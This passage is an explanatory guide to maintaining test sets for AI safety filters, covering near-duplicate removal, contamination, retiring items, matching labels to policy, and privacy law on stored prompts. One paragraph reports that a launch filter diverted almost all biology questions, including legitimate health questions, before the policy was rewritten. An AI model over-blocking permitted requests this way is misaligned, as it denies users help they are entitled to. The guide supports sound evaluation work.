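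Removing near-duplicates also requires different rules for each part. In the adversarial and abuse parts, a program can look for prompts with similar wording, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and pass likely copies to a person. The test maker keeps one prompt from each group and compares it with the filter's training data to guard against contamination. Repeated prompts in the random part should stay because users sent them that often. Both prompts in a matched pair should also stay because they are similar by design.

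Testing can reveal hidden items, because if the filter runs on another company's computers, that company receives every prompt. The maker can run the filter on its own machines, or get a written promise that the company will not store the prompts or train on them. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts to swap into its official test, and it requires developers who publish results from a retired version to label those results obsolete.

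Before retiring old items, the maker should run the same filter on the old and new versions of the test. If it catches 82% of the old items and 76% of the new ones, the new items are harder, and a later score of 76% on the new version would not mean the filter had got worse.

#### Labels and the filter's policy

The labels need to match the policy the filter enforces. Goh and colleagues base their definition of hate partly on the characteristics that Singapore's employment law protects, so some of their labels could be wrong elsewhere. AILuminate allows a chatbot to demean people for their political affiliation, but the researchers who labelled a day of tweets counted such attacks as hate.

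A policy can also change before the test set is updated. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the filter's constitution, produced new training data and retrained the filter. In its own tests, this reduced diverted biology requests by about 85%. A test set labelled under the launch policy would now count many correctly allowed health questions as misses. If each label is stored with the policy's version number, testers can see which items to check after a change.

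#### What the maker may store

Privacy law limits the use of real prompts. Ghosh and colleagues considered it almost impossible to use recorded prompts from real users because of privacy requirements and the nature of the texts. Goh and colleagues recommend including real interactions where possible but acknowledge the same obstacle. A chatbot's maker already holds its users' prompts, but privacy law can limit how long it keeps them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires organisations to delete or anonymise personal data once they no longer need it, and people can often demand erasure sooner.

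The filter's maker should restrict access to user prompts, set a date for deleting them, and mask personal details before anyone labels a prompt. As long as it can link a prompt to a user, it needs a way to find and remove that prompt on request. It can keep the filter's overall scores after deleting the prompts.

Some texts are unlawful to hold even with the names masked. US law forbids red-teaming with child sexual abuse material, so a US company should leave that material out of its test and work with an organisation that has legal authority to handle it.
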